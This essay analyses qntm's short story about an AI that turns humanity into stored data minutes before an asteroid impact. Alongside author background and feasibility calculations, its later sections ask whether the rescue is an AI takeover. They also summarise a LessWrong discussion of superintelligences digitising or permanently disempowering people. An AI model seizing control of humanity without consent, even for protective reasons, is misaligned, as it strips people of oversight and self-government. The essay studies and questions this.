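# qntm's "Valuable Humans in Transit"

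## The author, the publication and the ideas the story assumes

"Valuable Humans in Transit" is a very short science-fiction story by qntm, the pen name of the British programmer and writer Sam Hughes. The narrator is an artificial intelligence with a few minutes to save humanity from an asteroid. On Goodreads' *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* page, Aiden Aprt writes that a computer has fifteen minutes to try to save the world, and Oleksandr Zholud writes that the narrator saves humanity from the impact but that its work is only starting. Another reader writes in a January 2024 entry in an online book log, *Valuable Humans in Transit*, that the "nanotech apocalypse" turns out to be a last-ditch attempt to save people. Hughes put the story at the end of a collection that he self-published in 2022 and named after it.

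### qntm

Hughes was born in 1983 and has written science fiction since the early 2000s. Much of it is free to read on his website, qntm.org. His early long works came out as serials: *Ed* (2003–2005), *Fine Structure* (2006–2010) and *Ra* (2011–2018). According to the biography on Penguin Random House's *qntm* page, his preferred method is to take an interesting hypothetical and drive it "to breaking point and far beyond". That fits the title story well enough, since its hypothetical is what a very capable machine would do with a quarter of an hour's warning.

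He is best known for *There Is No Antimemetics Division*, a novel about antimemes, ideas that, unlike memes, resist spreading. It began in 2008 as an entry on the SCP Foundation wiki, a collaborative site where writers post mock case files about impossible objects and creatures. Hughes finished the serial in 2020 and published it as a book that year. Ballantine then bought the US rights and Del Rey the UK and Commonwealth rights, and a rewritten edition followed in 2025. The novel was shortlisted for the 2026 Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for science fiction.

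Uri Bram introduces qntm as a software engineer first and an author second in *QNTM on memes, anti-memes, and knowledge that doesn't want to be shared*. qntm also makes puzzle games, including Absurdle (2022), a version of Wordle in which the hidden word changes after every guess while staying consistent with all the earlier hints. The game reflects his habit of keeping strictly to the rules to see how bad things can get.

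### When the story first appeared

The story is older than the book. HPMOR Podcast released *sam513 & Valuable Humans In Transit*, an audio reading of two of Hughes's stories, on 7 January 2015, with links to the original texts. The podcast was usually devoted to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long serial by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is also a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Some of the story's early listeners will therefore have already known the ideas behind it. Because the story was online by January 2015, it could not have been influenced by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and its narrator belongs to an older tradition of fictional machines.

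The story was public by January 2015, but it is unclear how much earlier it appeared. The collection's Goodreads page gives a first publication date of 26 July 2006, which cannot be right for the book because it includes work from 2021. Perhaps somebody merged the record of a single older story with that of the collection. If so, the title story is an obvious candidate, but this is a guess.

### The collection

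The hardcover of *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories*, a collection of ten stories, came out in November 2022. FantLab, a Russian science-fiction database, lists it as independently published and 99 pages long. The paperback cost $5.99. AuthorWars gives its length as 107 pages, and Goodreads gives 101. The title story starts on page 89 of the hardcover, so it is at most eleven pages long.

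A reviewer at Call to Reason calls the pieces in *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* "not so much stories as scenarios" and sorts them into those that deal with computers and those that do not. Most deal with computers. In "The Frame-by-Frame", the subsystems of a self-driving vehicle confer about a possible human in the road ahead, and the car turns out to be less benevolent than it seems. "The Difference" is a chat log in which someone locked in a steel room begs for help from strangers who assume they are talking to a chatbot. "cripes does anybody remember Google People" is a series of Twitter posts about a user who reopens his account on a forgotten Google service and finds that the simulated version of himself has grown demanding. "I Don't Know, Timmy, Being God Is a Big Responsibility" is about what would follow if a computer with infinite processing power simulated everything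 exactly.

Other stories are about aliens and other worlds. In "If You Are Reading This", an ageing astronomer gives an admirer a tape that may hold a message from another civilisation. In "Gorge", a human fleet finds a perfectly round metal planet that swallows every probe and then makes its own versions of them. The parallel Earth in "A Powerful Culture" dumps its dangerous waste on other Earths, including ours, on the grounds that "legally speaking your Earth is as empty as Earth 2985b".

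In these summaries, people with power over others repeatedly find reasons not to count them. Someone reading the book in order meets the car, the chat room and the waste engineers before the machine that wants to save everyone, so it would be natural to distrust that machine.

### "Lena" and "Driver"

The two remaining stories are the most relevant to the last one because they concern uploads. An upload is a copy of a person's mind, stored as data, that a computer could in principle run. "Lena" is written as an encyclopedia article from the 2070s about the first upload, an image of the brain of a man named Acevedo. The file is called MMAcevedo, short for "Mnemonic Map/Acevedo". A link post on the forum LessWrong, *[Fiction] Lena (MMAcevedo)*, dates the image to 2031 in the story's timeline. It also reports that courts in the story have ruled that Acevedo has no right to restrict the image's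 use, so it can be copied freely.

People copy the upload of Acevedo and put the copies to work. The article describes this in the tone of a technical manual, and readers in stickynotememo's Hacker News thread *Lena by qntm (2021)* quote the details at length. The image spends 99.4 per cent of its time on task when the workload suits it. Operators secure its cooperation by supplying a "current date". Telling it that the biological Acevedo has died causes dismay and withdrawal, which reduces its output. Later commercial images compare well with it because they "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours". One Goodreads reviewer picks out the line in which the longest-lived copy suffers brain death at a subjective age of 145. Acevedo himself came to regard the upload as the greatest mistake of his life and wanted every copy deleted.

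Hughes took the title of "Lena" from a real case. In 1973 engineers began using a photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, from the November 1972 issue of *Playboy*, as a standard test picture for image processing. They did not ask her, and the picture stayed in use after she objected to it.

"Driver", which qntm calls a follow-up, is written in the same dry style. It is about another uploaded person, whose job is to control the other uploads. They need controlling because they tend to get stuck in boredom, confusion or what the text calls "non-functional protest states", a term that makes protest a kind of fault.

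Many readers took "Lena" as a forecast about brain scanning and argued over whether it could come true. qntm replied with an essay, "'Lena' isn't about uploading", which *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (2023) dates to January 2022. In it he explains that the story is about labour. The story describes a business's ideal, in which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API", the interface through which one program sends requests to another. Workers in that position have no power, and their employer doesn't have to think about pensions, healthcare and lunch breaks, or even pay them. The Goodreads reviewer Ed Erwin reports from the essay that qntm "doesn't really believe uploads are possible". This is Erwin's paraphrase, but it agrees with the rest of what qntm says about the story.

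The story itself gives some support to the labour reading. TophWells, a commenter in the stickynotememo thread, points out that operators repeat the cooperation routine every time they start a copy, when they could run it once and save the result. An engineer would soon have fixed that, so the routine makes better sense as a picture of workers who have to be broken in again each morning. Not everybody sees a stark choice between this reading and a literal one. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a MetaFilter discussion of the essay, one participant defends fiction that really does speculate about future problems, and another combines the two readings: "The uploading is far-fetched. The inhumanity is not." The same discussion quotes a comment of 26 January 2022 in which qntm claims only that he, like his readers, may have an opinion about what a story is about.

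A newer complaint is that "Lena" has dated. In the 2026 Hacker News thread, a user called matheist argues that language models have made simulated people an implausible way to get cheap intellectual work. Another user, morningsam, thinks the story anticipated language models rather well. MMAcevedo performs better when its operators lie to it, gets worse the longer a session lasts, and becomes less valuable as the world changes after its scan. Morningsam's view is more convincing, because the story mostly describes how an owner treats a mind that it can start, stop and duplicate, and that treatment does not depend on where the mind came from.

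Hughes did not write the rescue in the title story as a reply to "Lena". "Valuable Humans in Transit" was public at least five years before "Lena" existed. He did choose the order of the book, though, so he may well have wanted the contrast between the cruelty at the start and the kindness at the end.

### The ideas behind the story

Uploading is also discussed outside fiction. The Conversation's *Could we upload a brain to a computer* explains the hope of transhumanists, people who want technology to carry humans past their biological limits. A mind converted into data could live in virtual worlds and would be practically immortal, as long as it was backed up and the machine stayed on. The article concludes that this could not happen in the foreseeable future, and that the concept has problems deeper than the practical ones. One is whether the copy would be the same person or only somebody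 who remembers being that person. A story can assume that the technology works, but it cannot so easily assume an answer to that question.

The question becomes more pressing with *destructive scanning*, which means recording a body or brain in enough detail to copy it, by a process that destroys the original. Acevedo survived his scan and was able to complain about it. A critic in Strange Horizons discusses uploads in other fiction who are the only remaining version of a consciousness, because the process has destroyed the body. Whether such a person has travelled or died depends on what one thinks a person is, and an observer who saw only the bodies could not tell.

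*Grey goo* is an imagined disaster in which self-copying microscopic machines consume the living world. If every machine builds another, their number doubles with each round, and thirty rounds turn one machine into about a billion. The machines could be deadly without being hostile, because they would use living things as raw material for more copies.

Grey goo is an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A large enough asteroid is a natural example, while grey goo would require somebody to build the first machine.

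A *superintelligence* is a machine mind far more capable than any human at almost every intellectual task. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI*, an essay on LessWrong, sketches how one might arise: AI systems become better than people at building AI systems, the new systems build still better ones, and within a few years this produces minds vastly beyond ours, which then work on disease, ageing and war. If readers describe qntm's narrator correctly, it is near the end of this process. The Goodreads reviewer Callibso calls it a far advanced AI, and it would almost have to be one to plan and carry out the rescue of a species in minutes.

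Whether such a mind is good news depends on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want or would endorse. These can differ in an emergency. An unconscious patient wants nothing at that moment, so a surgeon acts on a judgement about what the patient would endorse. A machine with fifteen minutes and billions of people to consider is in the surgeon's position, except that nobody has licensed it and no hospital will review its decisions afterwards.

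*Takeover* means that an AI gains decisive control over humanity's future without humanity's agreement. The definition applies whatever the AI's motives, though people usually picture a hostile machine. An AI that seized control to protect people, and did protect them, would still have taken over.

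## What happens in the story, and what the rescue would take

This plot summary is based on reviews by readers, most of whom wrote a sentence or two about the story. Together, they mention the asteroid, the fifteen-minute limit and the microscopic machines that seem to be ending the world, but little else.

None of these readers says how the narrator came to exist, when it first noticed the asteroid or which other plans it considered. The Goodreads reviewer Callibso describes a machine recounting its own rescue attempt. The January 2024 book log lists the story among those where "you think you know how the story is going" until some expectation proves wrong. So Hughes probably shows the destruction first and explains it afterwards, by having the narrator describe what it is doing before it gives the reason. The story is eleven small pages long at most.

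Two Goodreads reviews offer clues about the ending. Oleksandr Zholud says the narrator's work is "only starting", and Stephan calls the story excellent up to the very last sentence and thinks it closes the book well. Neither reviewer names the task that remains. The obvious candidate is putting people back, which would require somewhere for them to live and, if the machines have taken their bodies apart, new bodies.

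### Who destroys the Earth, and what becomes of the people

The asteroid is more likely than the narrator to be the main threat to the Earth. Zholud writes of an asteroid impact, and a German-language review on the same site treats the story as a possible answer to what to do when an asteroid hits the Earth and threatens to wreck everything again ("again" presumably refers to the dinosaurs). Drivebycuriosity (2025), in *Science Fiction*, lists "a meteor disaster" among the book's subjects without naming the story, but no other story in the book fits. Nobody reports that the narrator sets out to destroy the planet. Most likely, the machines do terrible visible damage in the last minutes before an impact that would have done worse. It is unclear how much of the planet they consume.

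It is also unclear whether the narrator keeps people as data, as matter or as both. Stephan says that most of the stories are about intelligence that is neither fully human nor fully computer, and particularly about scanning human minds into computers. Aiden Aprt says the title story is a lot like the Bobiverse, Dennis E. Taylor's novels about an uploaded software engineer who runs a self-copying space probe. The comparison suggests data, but not conclusively, because Taylor's probes also help to evacuate a ruined Earth and Aprt may have had that in mind. Data is still the better guess, for reasons of weight discussed below.

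The reviews don't help settle whether people are conscious in transit, which depends on how they are stored. A stored record that no computer is running does nothing, and there is no reason to think it feels anything. The upload in "Lena" is remarkable because a computer can run it. The narrator could in principle run its passengers during the journey, but it would then have to build computers for eight billion minds as well as the storage, by the same deadline. Leaving them switched off would be much simpler. A person stored this way would go from an ordinary moment on Earth to an ordinary moment somewhere else with nothing in between, assuming the same person wakes up.

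### The title

Hughes seems to have adapted the title from "valuables in transit", a term insurers and security firms use for cash, jewellery and similar goods being moved between safe places. If so, the title describes people as cargo, which fits the idea that they travel as stored records better than the idea that they travel as passengers in seats.

The word "valuable" is slightly uncomfortable at the end of this book, because the upload in "Lena" is also valuable, in the sense that there is a market for it. The narrator appears to mean that people are worth saving regardless of what they can be made to do. "In transit" fits Zholud's account of the ending, since goods in transit have left one place but not yet reached the other.

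### Why not move the asteroid?

The figures from here on are illustrations and do not come from the story, except where they come from "Lena".

An asteroid travelling at 20 kilometres a second is 18,000 kilometres away fifteen minutes before impact, less than a twentieth of the distance to the Moon. To make it miss, the narrator would have to shift its path sideways by about the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres. Doing that in fifteen minutes takes a sideways speed of about 7 kilometres a second. For a rock ten kilometres across, roughly the size of the one that ended the dinosaurs, that would take the energy of about nine million megatons of TNT. Deflection would be a good plan if the narrator had started long before. With ten years' warning, the same crude calculation gives a sideways speed of two centimetres a second.

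If the narrator thinks a million times faster than a person, fifteen minutes gives it the equivalent of 28 years to think. It could compare a very large number of plans and simulate the best of them. But more thinking time would not remove the physical limits on moving matter, heat and data, which cause every difficulty described below.

### Getting the machines to everyone

The narrator first needs machines wherever there are people. Suppose that each machine is a thousandth of a millimetre across and weighs a million-millionth of a gram, and that recording one person takes a gram of machines. Eight billion people then need 8,000 tonnes of them. Growing that mass from a single machine takes 73 doublings, so even if the narrator spent the entire fifteen minutes on copying, each doubling could last only twelve seconds. The bacterium *E. coli*, a very good self-copier of about the same size,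 needs around twenty minutes to divide in ideal conditions, so it would not finish its first division before the asteroid arrived. Starting with one kilogram of machines cuts the number of doublings to 23 and allows 39 seconds for each, which is still far faster than *E. coli*.

Distance is a worse problem. The far side of the world is 20,000 kilometres away, and to get there in fifteen minutes a machine would have to travel at 22 kilometres a second, about twice Earth's escape velocity. A cloud spreading from one laboratory therefore couldn't reach the whole world in time. A radio signal covers the same distance in less than a tenth of a second, so the practical plan is to send designs by radio and build the machines from local material. This assumes that something in every region can already receive the design and build the first copy. Either such equipment is common in the narrator's world,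 or somebody distributed it in advance.

Many people would also be hard to reach, because at any moment some are in aircraft, mines or submarines, and a great many are behind closed doors.

### Grey goo with a designer

The Call to Reason reviewer says that two stories in the book are about nanotechnology, and finds in one of them the point that grey goo is impossible unless an intelligence is driving the machines and can design different ones for different environments. The reviewer doesn't say which story makes this point. One of the two is surely the title story, and the other is probably "Gorge", which has a planet that swallows probes. The title story is the better fit, because it has an intelligence in charge and a whole living planet for the machines to cope with, but the match isn't certain.

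A self-copying machine needs raw materials, energy and tools for turning the materials into copies. Seawater, concrete, dry sand and living tissue supply different materials and energy and require different tools, so a machine built for tissue stops when it reaches the pavement. A machine that carried tools for every material would be larger and more complicated, so each copy would take longer to make, and simpler rivals would outgrow it wherever conditions suited them. Over billions of years, life has produced millions of specialists but no organism that eats everything everywhere.

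A mind in charge removes the obstacle because it can see where one design is failing, work out another and send it to the machines on the spot. This changes the usual picture of grey goo, in which nobody is in control and the disaster is an accident. If only directed goo can cover a planet, then any goo that is doing so has a director, and it makes sense to ask what the director wants. People watching the goo come under the door would have no way to find out. The rescue also needs direction because the machines have to tell a person from a sofa and treat the two differently, which plain destruction doesn't require.

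### Waste heat

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), the American nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out how fast self-copying machines could eat the living world ("ecophagy" means the eating of an ecosystem). Taking matter apart and rebuilding it chemically gives off heat, and Freitas assumed the process would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram. On that assumption, machines that kept the extra warming of the planet to about 4°C would need around twenty months to finish. Faster machines would run hotter, and people would notice them sooner.

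If the narrator's machines consumed the whole living world in the fifteen minutes before the impact, they would give off heat about 58,000 times as fast as in Freitas's slow case, which takes twenty months, and the rescue would cook the planet before the asteroid hit. But Freitas's slow case is the pace at which goo might escape detection, not an absolute speed limit, and the narrator has no need to hide.

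It also doesn't need to consume everything. The bodies of eight billion people, at an average of 50 kilograms including children, come to 400 million tonnes. Rebuilding them at Freitas's figure for energy per kilogram would release 4 × 10^19 joules, enough to warm the atmosphere by less than a hundredth of a degree. The heat would still be catastrophic for each person, because each body's share is 5 billion joules, about as much as exploding 1.2 tonnes of TNT and forty times what it would take to boil the body away.

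The machines would thus destroy what they were meant to record, unless they used far less energy than Freitas assumed. To keep a brain from warming by more than 10°C without outside cooling, they would have to use nearly 3,000 times less energy per kilogram. That may be possible if they read the tissue and leave most of its chemistry unchanged. Freitas's figure is for machines that turn living matter into more machines, but a rescuer can build its machines elsewhere, from soil or masonry, before it touches anyone.

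### Recording a person

Rescuing eight billion people in fifteen minutes means averaging about 8.9 million people a second, or a ninth of a microsecond each if the narrator handled them one at a time. The narrator would obviously have machines work on everybody at once, so each person can have several minutes, and the average rate matters much less than how quickly the machines can read a single brain.

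They would probably have to stop all brain activity before scanning the tissue. Nerve cells change state within thousandths of a second, so a five-minute scan would record one part of the brain at the start of a thought and another part long after it. Stopping the brain first is the simplest way to avoid this. To the person, this would presumably feel like a general anaesthetic, and it would happen before any dismantling.

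The amount of data to record depends on how much detail a mind needs. The blog post *As a friend described it* quotes a passage from "Lena" in which the original file is 974.3 pebibytes, or about 1.1 × 10^18 bytes. According to the same passage, earlier snapshots of living brains existed, but they built up errors and crashed when anyone tried to run them. A rescuer in a hurry would have to worry about this, because a record can look complete and still fail when somebody tries to wake the person up.

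Real measurements suggest that Hughes's figure is, if anything, low. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes a 1.4-petabyte (1.4 million gigabyte) map of a piece of brain half the size of a grain of rice, containing about 16,000 nerve cells and 150 million connections. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* gives the volume as about one cubic millimetre. A whole brain is some 1.3 million times larger, so at the same density it would fill 1.8 × 10^21 bytes, about 1,700 times the size of the file in "Lena". Much of that is raw image data, and a machine that could identify the important parts could discard most of it, but nobody yet knows what is safe to discard.

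### Storing the records and getting them clear

At the size given for a brain image in "Lena", eight billion people come to about 8.8 × 10^27 bytes. Each person would fill about 37,000 hard disks of 30 terabytes. But if 100 carbon atoms could hold one bit, a person would fit into less than 20 milligrams of carbon, about the weight of a grain of rice, and all of humanity into 140 tonnes.

Finally, the cargo has to leave the Earth, which takes a speed of 11.2 kilometres a second. The table compares the kinetic energy three cargoes would need, ignoring air resistance and the weight of any vehicle.

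| Cargo | Mass | Energy to leave the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the size given in "Lena" | 140 tonnes | 2 kilotons of TNT |
| Records at the density of the real brain map | 230,000 tonnes | 3.5 megatons |
| Everyone's bodies | 400 million tonnes | 6,000 megatons |

This is why the passengers are more likely to be data than living people. Living passengers would also need air and gentle acceleration. At three times the force of gravity, it takes more than six minutes to reach the necessary speed, and the very old and the very ill might not survive it. Data can be accelerated as hard as the launcher allows.

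The narrator might prefer to transmit the records instead of launching anything. Sending them all within fifteen minutes would take about twenty beams of visible light per person, with each wave carrying one bit. It would also take a receiver off the Earth with enough storage for everyone's records, which the narrator would need to have built already.

Recording the rest of the body atom by atom is impractical, because at 100 atoms for each bit, the record would weigh far more than the person. A genome fits into less than two gigabytes, a tiny fraction of what the brain record needs. The narrator could keep the genome and a rough description of the adult body, then grow or build a new body later. It would be a good likeness, perhaps without the old injuries.

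That later work has no deadline. The narrator would have to find 400 million tonnes of suitable matter, and a place with air, water and food, before it woke anyone in a biological body. Restoring everyone at a rate of one person per second would then take about 250 years.

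## Whether the rescue is also a takeover

A machine that turns every living person into stored data within fifteen minutes has gained decisive control over humanity's future, almost certainly without humanity's agreement. So if the narrator does keep people as data, which seems likely, the rescue is a takeover for as long as it lasts. Whether it wrongs anybody is harder to judge, and depends partly on the narrator's reasons and on whether people had any say, but mostly on what the narrator does with them after the asteroid hits.

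### Why the narrator values people

Readers describe what the narrator does but say almost nothing about why. No reviewer mentions a creator's instruction, a fondness for people or a debt the narrator thinks it owes them. The best evidence of its motive is the word "valuable" in the title.

"Valuable" in the title could mean that people matter in themselves, or only that they are useful to the narrator, as the upload in "Lena" is to the companies that run it. The scale of the rescue makes it unlikely that the narrator wants labour. If it did, it could record one good worker and copy the file eight billion times, and would have no reason to rush to collect toddlers and the dying.

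The trade phrase behind the title suggests another possibility. The crew of an armoured van need not care about the cash they carry. It is valuable to its owners, and the crew's job is to deliver it. If the narrator thinks like a carrier, it holds people on behalf of their owners, who are the people themselves, and owes them delivery. This reading fits the title best, though it is an inference from four words.

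Readers also have to decide why the narrator is concerned about humans. Its builders may have instructed it to keep humans alive, or it may have come to care about what humans want. Its behaviour during the fifteen minutes would look the same either way. Afterwards, a machine that only had to keep humans alive could leave them in storage for ever and still have followed its instructions.

### Whether there is an asteroid

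The narrator tells its own story, and no reviewer mentions a second character who confirms the danger. The reviewers all take the asteroid as real, and they are probably right, because at least one would surely have said so if Hughes had exposed the rescue as a lie.

People on the ground could in principle have checked whether the asteroid was real. On the earlier assumptions, a rock ten kilometres across and fifteen minutes away would look about a sixteenth as wide as the full Moon. If it approached over the night side of the Earth, it would be brighter than Venus and visible to anyone there with a clear sky, but people on the other side of the planet would have to rely on others' reports.

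Checking afterwards could be much harder, because the narrator would control what people saw when they woke. They could look for the wreck of the Earth if it gave them bodies and telescopes, but if it ran them inside a simulation, all their evidence would come from the narrator. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on ways the future could go wrong, imagines the worst version of this using CelestAI, a machine that runs a virtual world in the 2012 fan novel *Friendship Is Optimal*. A person lives in "a terrarium of CelestAI at every scale you can see", where the other inhabitants may be CelestAI in disguise. Nobody in that position could find out whether the danger had ever existed.

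### Asking eight billion people

No reader describes the narrator asking anyone's permission. The narrator's best defence is the principle that lets doctors treat a patient who cannot consent in time. Lord Goff set out the English version in the 1989 House of Lords case *Re F*. There must be a need to act when it is not practicable to communicate with the person affected, and the rescuer must do what a reasonable person would do in that person's best interests. The defence does not cover acting against the person's known wishes.

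Most of this fits the story well. The danger is minutes away, most people, and perhaps all, would otherwise die, and nobody could properly consult eight billion people in time. Similarly, we would not praise a doctor for respecting autonomy if they let a patient die because the consent form was unsigned.

But most of the people in the story are awake, unlike the usual emergency patient. A machine that can send designs around the world by radio could presumably also message every telephone to say that an asteroid is coming, that it can record people and rebuild them later, and that anyone who objects can refuse. Many people would never see the message, and many would be asleep or too young to understand it. The emergency principle covers them, but it doesn't obviously cover an adult who read the message and refused.

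The Ontario Court of Appeal dealt with a refusal of this kind in *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). A doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a car crash, although she carried a card identifying her as a Jehovah's Witness and refusing transfusions under any circumstances. He may well have saved her life. The court upheld a $20,000 award against him for battery, because the card was a valid refusal and the emergency did not override it. Some people would refuse the narrator on religious grounds, and others because they think the process would kill them.

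There is a decent argument for recording people who refuse. Someone the narrator records against her will can later ask it to delete the record, while someone it leaves behind cannot change her mind. A refusal made after ten minutes of terror, on a subject she has never thought about, is also a poor guide to what she would want on reflection. This argument works for people who are merely frightened, but it is much weaker for someone who has thought carefully about it and believes that the machines will end her life and build a stranger who remembers it. On her view, she will not exist afterwards to reverse the decision.

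### Survivor or copy

Destructive scanning cannot be undone, even if the narrator later builds everyone a new body. Is the person who wakes up the one who was scanned?

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard version of this puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller enters a teletransporter on Earth. It records the state of every cell, destroying his brain and body, and sends the information by radio to Mars, where another machine builds a replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and even has the cut from that morning's shave. In Parfit's second version, a newer scanner records the traveller without destroying him, and he talks to his replica on Mars, but the scan has damaged his heart and he will die within days. It now seems odd to tell him that he will survive on Mars.

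Parfit answered that identity is not what matters. In another of his cases, surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both patients wake with his memories and character. The man cannot be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Yet if only one transplant had worked, everyone would say he had survived, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what mattered was the psychological connection between the man and whoever came later, made up of memories, intentions and character carried forward in overlapping chains. He thought this connection could have any cause, including a scanner and a radio link. On that view, what happens to the narrator's passengers is about as good as ordinary survival.

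The opposing view is that a person is a particular living body, or at least a particular brain, and dies when the machines take it apart. Its defenders can point to the traveller with the damaged heart. His replica's good health doesn't help him, and destroying him at the moment of scanning wouldn't help him either. It would only mean that he was no longer there to object. Parfit accepted that his own conclusion was hard to believe, but thought the traveller's fear was a mistake. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a LessWrong post about humanity's future under superintelligence, takes the opposing view and has decided against cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, because the result would be less like oneself than like a twin brother who branched off unusually late.

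Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive teletransportation or uploading. In the 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 35 per cent of respondents favoured survival in the teletransporter case and 40 per cent favoured death. For a brain replaced by a digital emulation, about 27 per cent favoured survival and 54 per cent favoured death. The narrator's rescue would therefore be slightly easier to defend if the narrator gave people new bodies than if it ran them as software.

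This disagreement matters less if the asteroid is real. If the original does die, somebody near the point of impact loses a few minutes of life, and in exchange a person who remembers her children can look after them. Somebody on the far side of the world may lose more, perhaps hours or months in the ruins. Most people would probably accept the exchange. But if the narrator is mistaken about the asteroid, or lying, the originals lose the rest of their normal lives, and it matters a great deal which theory of identity is correct. The narrator is confident about both the asteroid and identity, and it is risking eight billion lives on being right about at least one of them.

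Gavin, another Goodreads reviewer, attributes the cruelty elsewhere in the book to having "a theory which lets you and no imagination to give you caution". The narrator also needs a theory that permits its actions. It has a better excuse than the waste engineers of "A Powerful Culture", because everyone would have died if it had waited for a better theory.

### After the emergency

In Cold Takes' *Imagining yourself as a digital person*, a character named Alice has gone digital and lost her old body, but denies that she is dead. She fears death because there would be nobody like her in the world, her plans would come to nothing, and the people who care about her could no longer reach her. None of this has happened to Alice, but all of it is true of a person in storage for as long as the storage lasts. Parfit's view has a similar consequence, because it holds that what matters is a connection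 to some later person, and a file that nobody runs or rebuilds isn't a person. So even on the theories most favorable to the narrator, recording people doesn't save them until they wake up.

This puts people in a weak position. *Why should anyone boot *you* up?* imagines a person whose brain is scanned perfectly after death. The scan is stored durably, but running it becomes affordable only a thousand years later, when everyone who loved the person is dead. Running a mind still costs money, and nobody alive has an obvious reason to pay for it. The narrator's passengers have one advantage over this person because their friends and relatives are in storage too. Once a few people are awake, they will ask for the rest. Until then nobody can ask for anything, and no court or government exists outside the archive.

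The emergency principle doesn't cover this period. In *Re F*, Lord Goff said that a surgeon treating someone who is temporarily unconscious should do no more than is reasonably required before the patient comes round. In the Canadian case *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon performing a caesarean found tumours in the patient's womb and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her a dangerous second pregnancy. His medical reasons were sensible, but the court held him liable because she was in no immediate danger and he could have asked her later. The narrator can likewise use the emergency to justify recording people and getting them away from the impact, but not to justify choosing where they will live, what sort of bodies they will have or who will govern them.

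The narrator could also ask quite early, since it would need only one awake human to begin a conversation and one computer capable of running a mind. A better plan would be to wake several thousand people from every part of the world and let them decide how to proceed. The narrator would still have a good deal of power, because it has to choose the first group. At the one person per second imagined earlier, the first million would be awake in under twelve days, centuries before the last person. Whoever wakes first will write the laws and take the best land. A random draw would at least stop the narrator from filling the first group with people likely to support it.

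If the narrator kept its recordings after restoring people, it could do to anyone what the companies in "Lena" do to Acevedo. To hand over power fully, it would have to give people control of their own recordings, including the power to delete them, and some way to stop the narrator. It might object that a powerful guardian makes another disaster less likely, but that is a reason for people to appoint it themselves once they are awake.

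Zholud's remark that the work is "only starting" can be read in two ways. If the narrator's remaining work is to put people back and let them run their own affairs, the takeover is real but temporary. If the narrator intends to manage them indefinitely, the asteroid only gave it an opportunity to take over.

### Digitising people to clear the ground

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post that was online by September 2025, makes an argument that closely resembles Hughes's plot, although neither the post nor its replies mention the story. The post defines permanent disempowerment as a future in which humans survive and live well but can never obtain more than a tiny share of the universe's resources, because AIs hold the rest. The author thinks this is the most likely result if AI development continues on its present course.

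The post argues that a mature superintelligence would have all the technology it wants, so only matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe would limit it. Giving humans an excellent life would take a tiny share of its matter. It would have no use for their labour, and so no reason to treat them as people treat factory-farmed animals, which suffer as a side effect of being useful. A slight concern for human welfare would be enough to make it provide that life, the kind of concern people might feel for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could preserve safely using almost no resources. The post suggests that training on human writing might produce that much concern.

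One commenter objects that a superintelligence might turn the whole living world into computing hardware before it had any way of storing people, if it found that most efficient and preferred results sooner rather than later. Another uses Yudkowsky's analogy that billionaires do not hand you a couple of dollars, even though doing so would be about as small a sacrifice for them as leaving the Earth its sunlight would be for such an AI.

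A reply defending the post concedes that the AI would have to decide to keep humanity while some of it was left. It suggests that the most efficient option "might be to digitize everyone" and run or rebuild them when more convenient. The AI would have a reason to hurry because distant galaxies move permanently out of reach as the universe expands. The reply estimates that delay would lose about one galaxy every few years. The post counts some four billion reachable galaxies, so at one every three years, a century's delay would lose about 33 of them, less than a hundred-millionth of the total. An AI that digitised everyone to avoid that loss would preserve people, but it would treat the loss as more important than waiting for their permission.

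Another reply describes a worse bargain, in which a very stingy superintelligence could skip the recordings, keep some genetic data and the internet's archives, and restart humanity later with AIs playing the first generation of parents and neighbours. This would kill everyone now living, according to the reply, while preserving "the future of humanity". The phrase "humans in transit" in Hughes's title suggests particular people. Restarting the species from its genes would lose all of them, and Parfit's theory would not help, because the new people would not inherit anyone's memories.

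Other participants doubt that such slight concern for people would be stable, because an AI that cared a little less would let them die out and one that cared a little more would share power with them. One points to how humans have treated indigenous peoples and other species. Another answers that people do spend something on endangered animals, and that the same fraction of an AI's resources would be plenty. The first replies that "we don't get to choose what existence means". Someone else suggests that an AI might preserve humans to prove its trustworthiness to aliens, or to whoever might be running our universe as a simulation. People would then be valuable to the AI as evidence of its good conduct, and it could keep them in storage for that purpose.

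The defender of the post gives a 20 per cent chance of extinction and perhaps a 2 per cent chance that humanity gets a significant part of the cosmos. In most of the remaining cases, humans live comfortably but have no power, possibly without direct access to the physical world so that they can do no damage. These are one person's guesses, and although keeping people alive would take few resources, that does not show that any AI will want to do it. *Planning for preservation in the age of AI* is less optimistic. It says that a superintelligence might boil the oceans to power the factories that turn the Earth into self-copying space probes, and that even an AI with some affection for humanity could make the transition catastrophic.

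To people on the ground, all this might look just like the rescue in the story. But readers say that an asteroid creates the need for storage in Hughes's story, whereas the AI in the thread creates it by wanting the planet. If that AI did nothing, people would go on with their lives, so it couldn't justify digitising them as a response to an emergency. After the asteroid hits, the narrator needs to keep people stored only until it has built somewhere for them to live. An AI that digitised people because it had better uses for their planet would still have the same reason to keep them stored a thousand years later.

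## What readers have said since 2022

Readers have made about ten public remarks on the title story, not counting any comments on qntm.org, where readers can respond to individual stories. None is longer than a few sentences, and most are from people reviewing the whole book. A search by title finds no thread about the story on LessWrong, Hacker News or r/rational, Reddit's forum for rational fiction. Ten people are too few to represent the opinion of any community.

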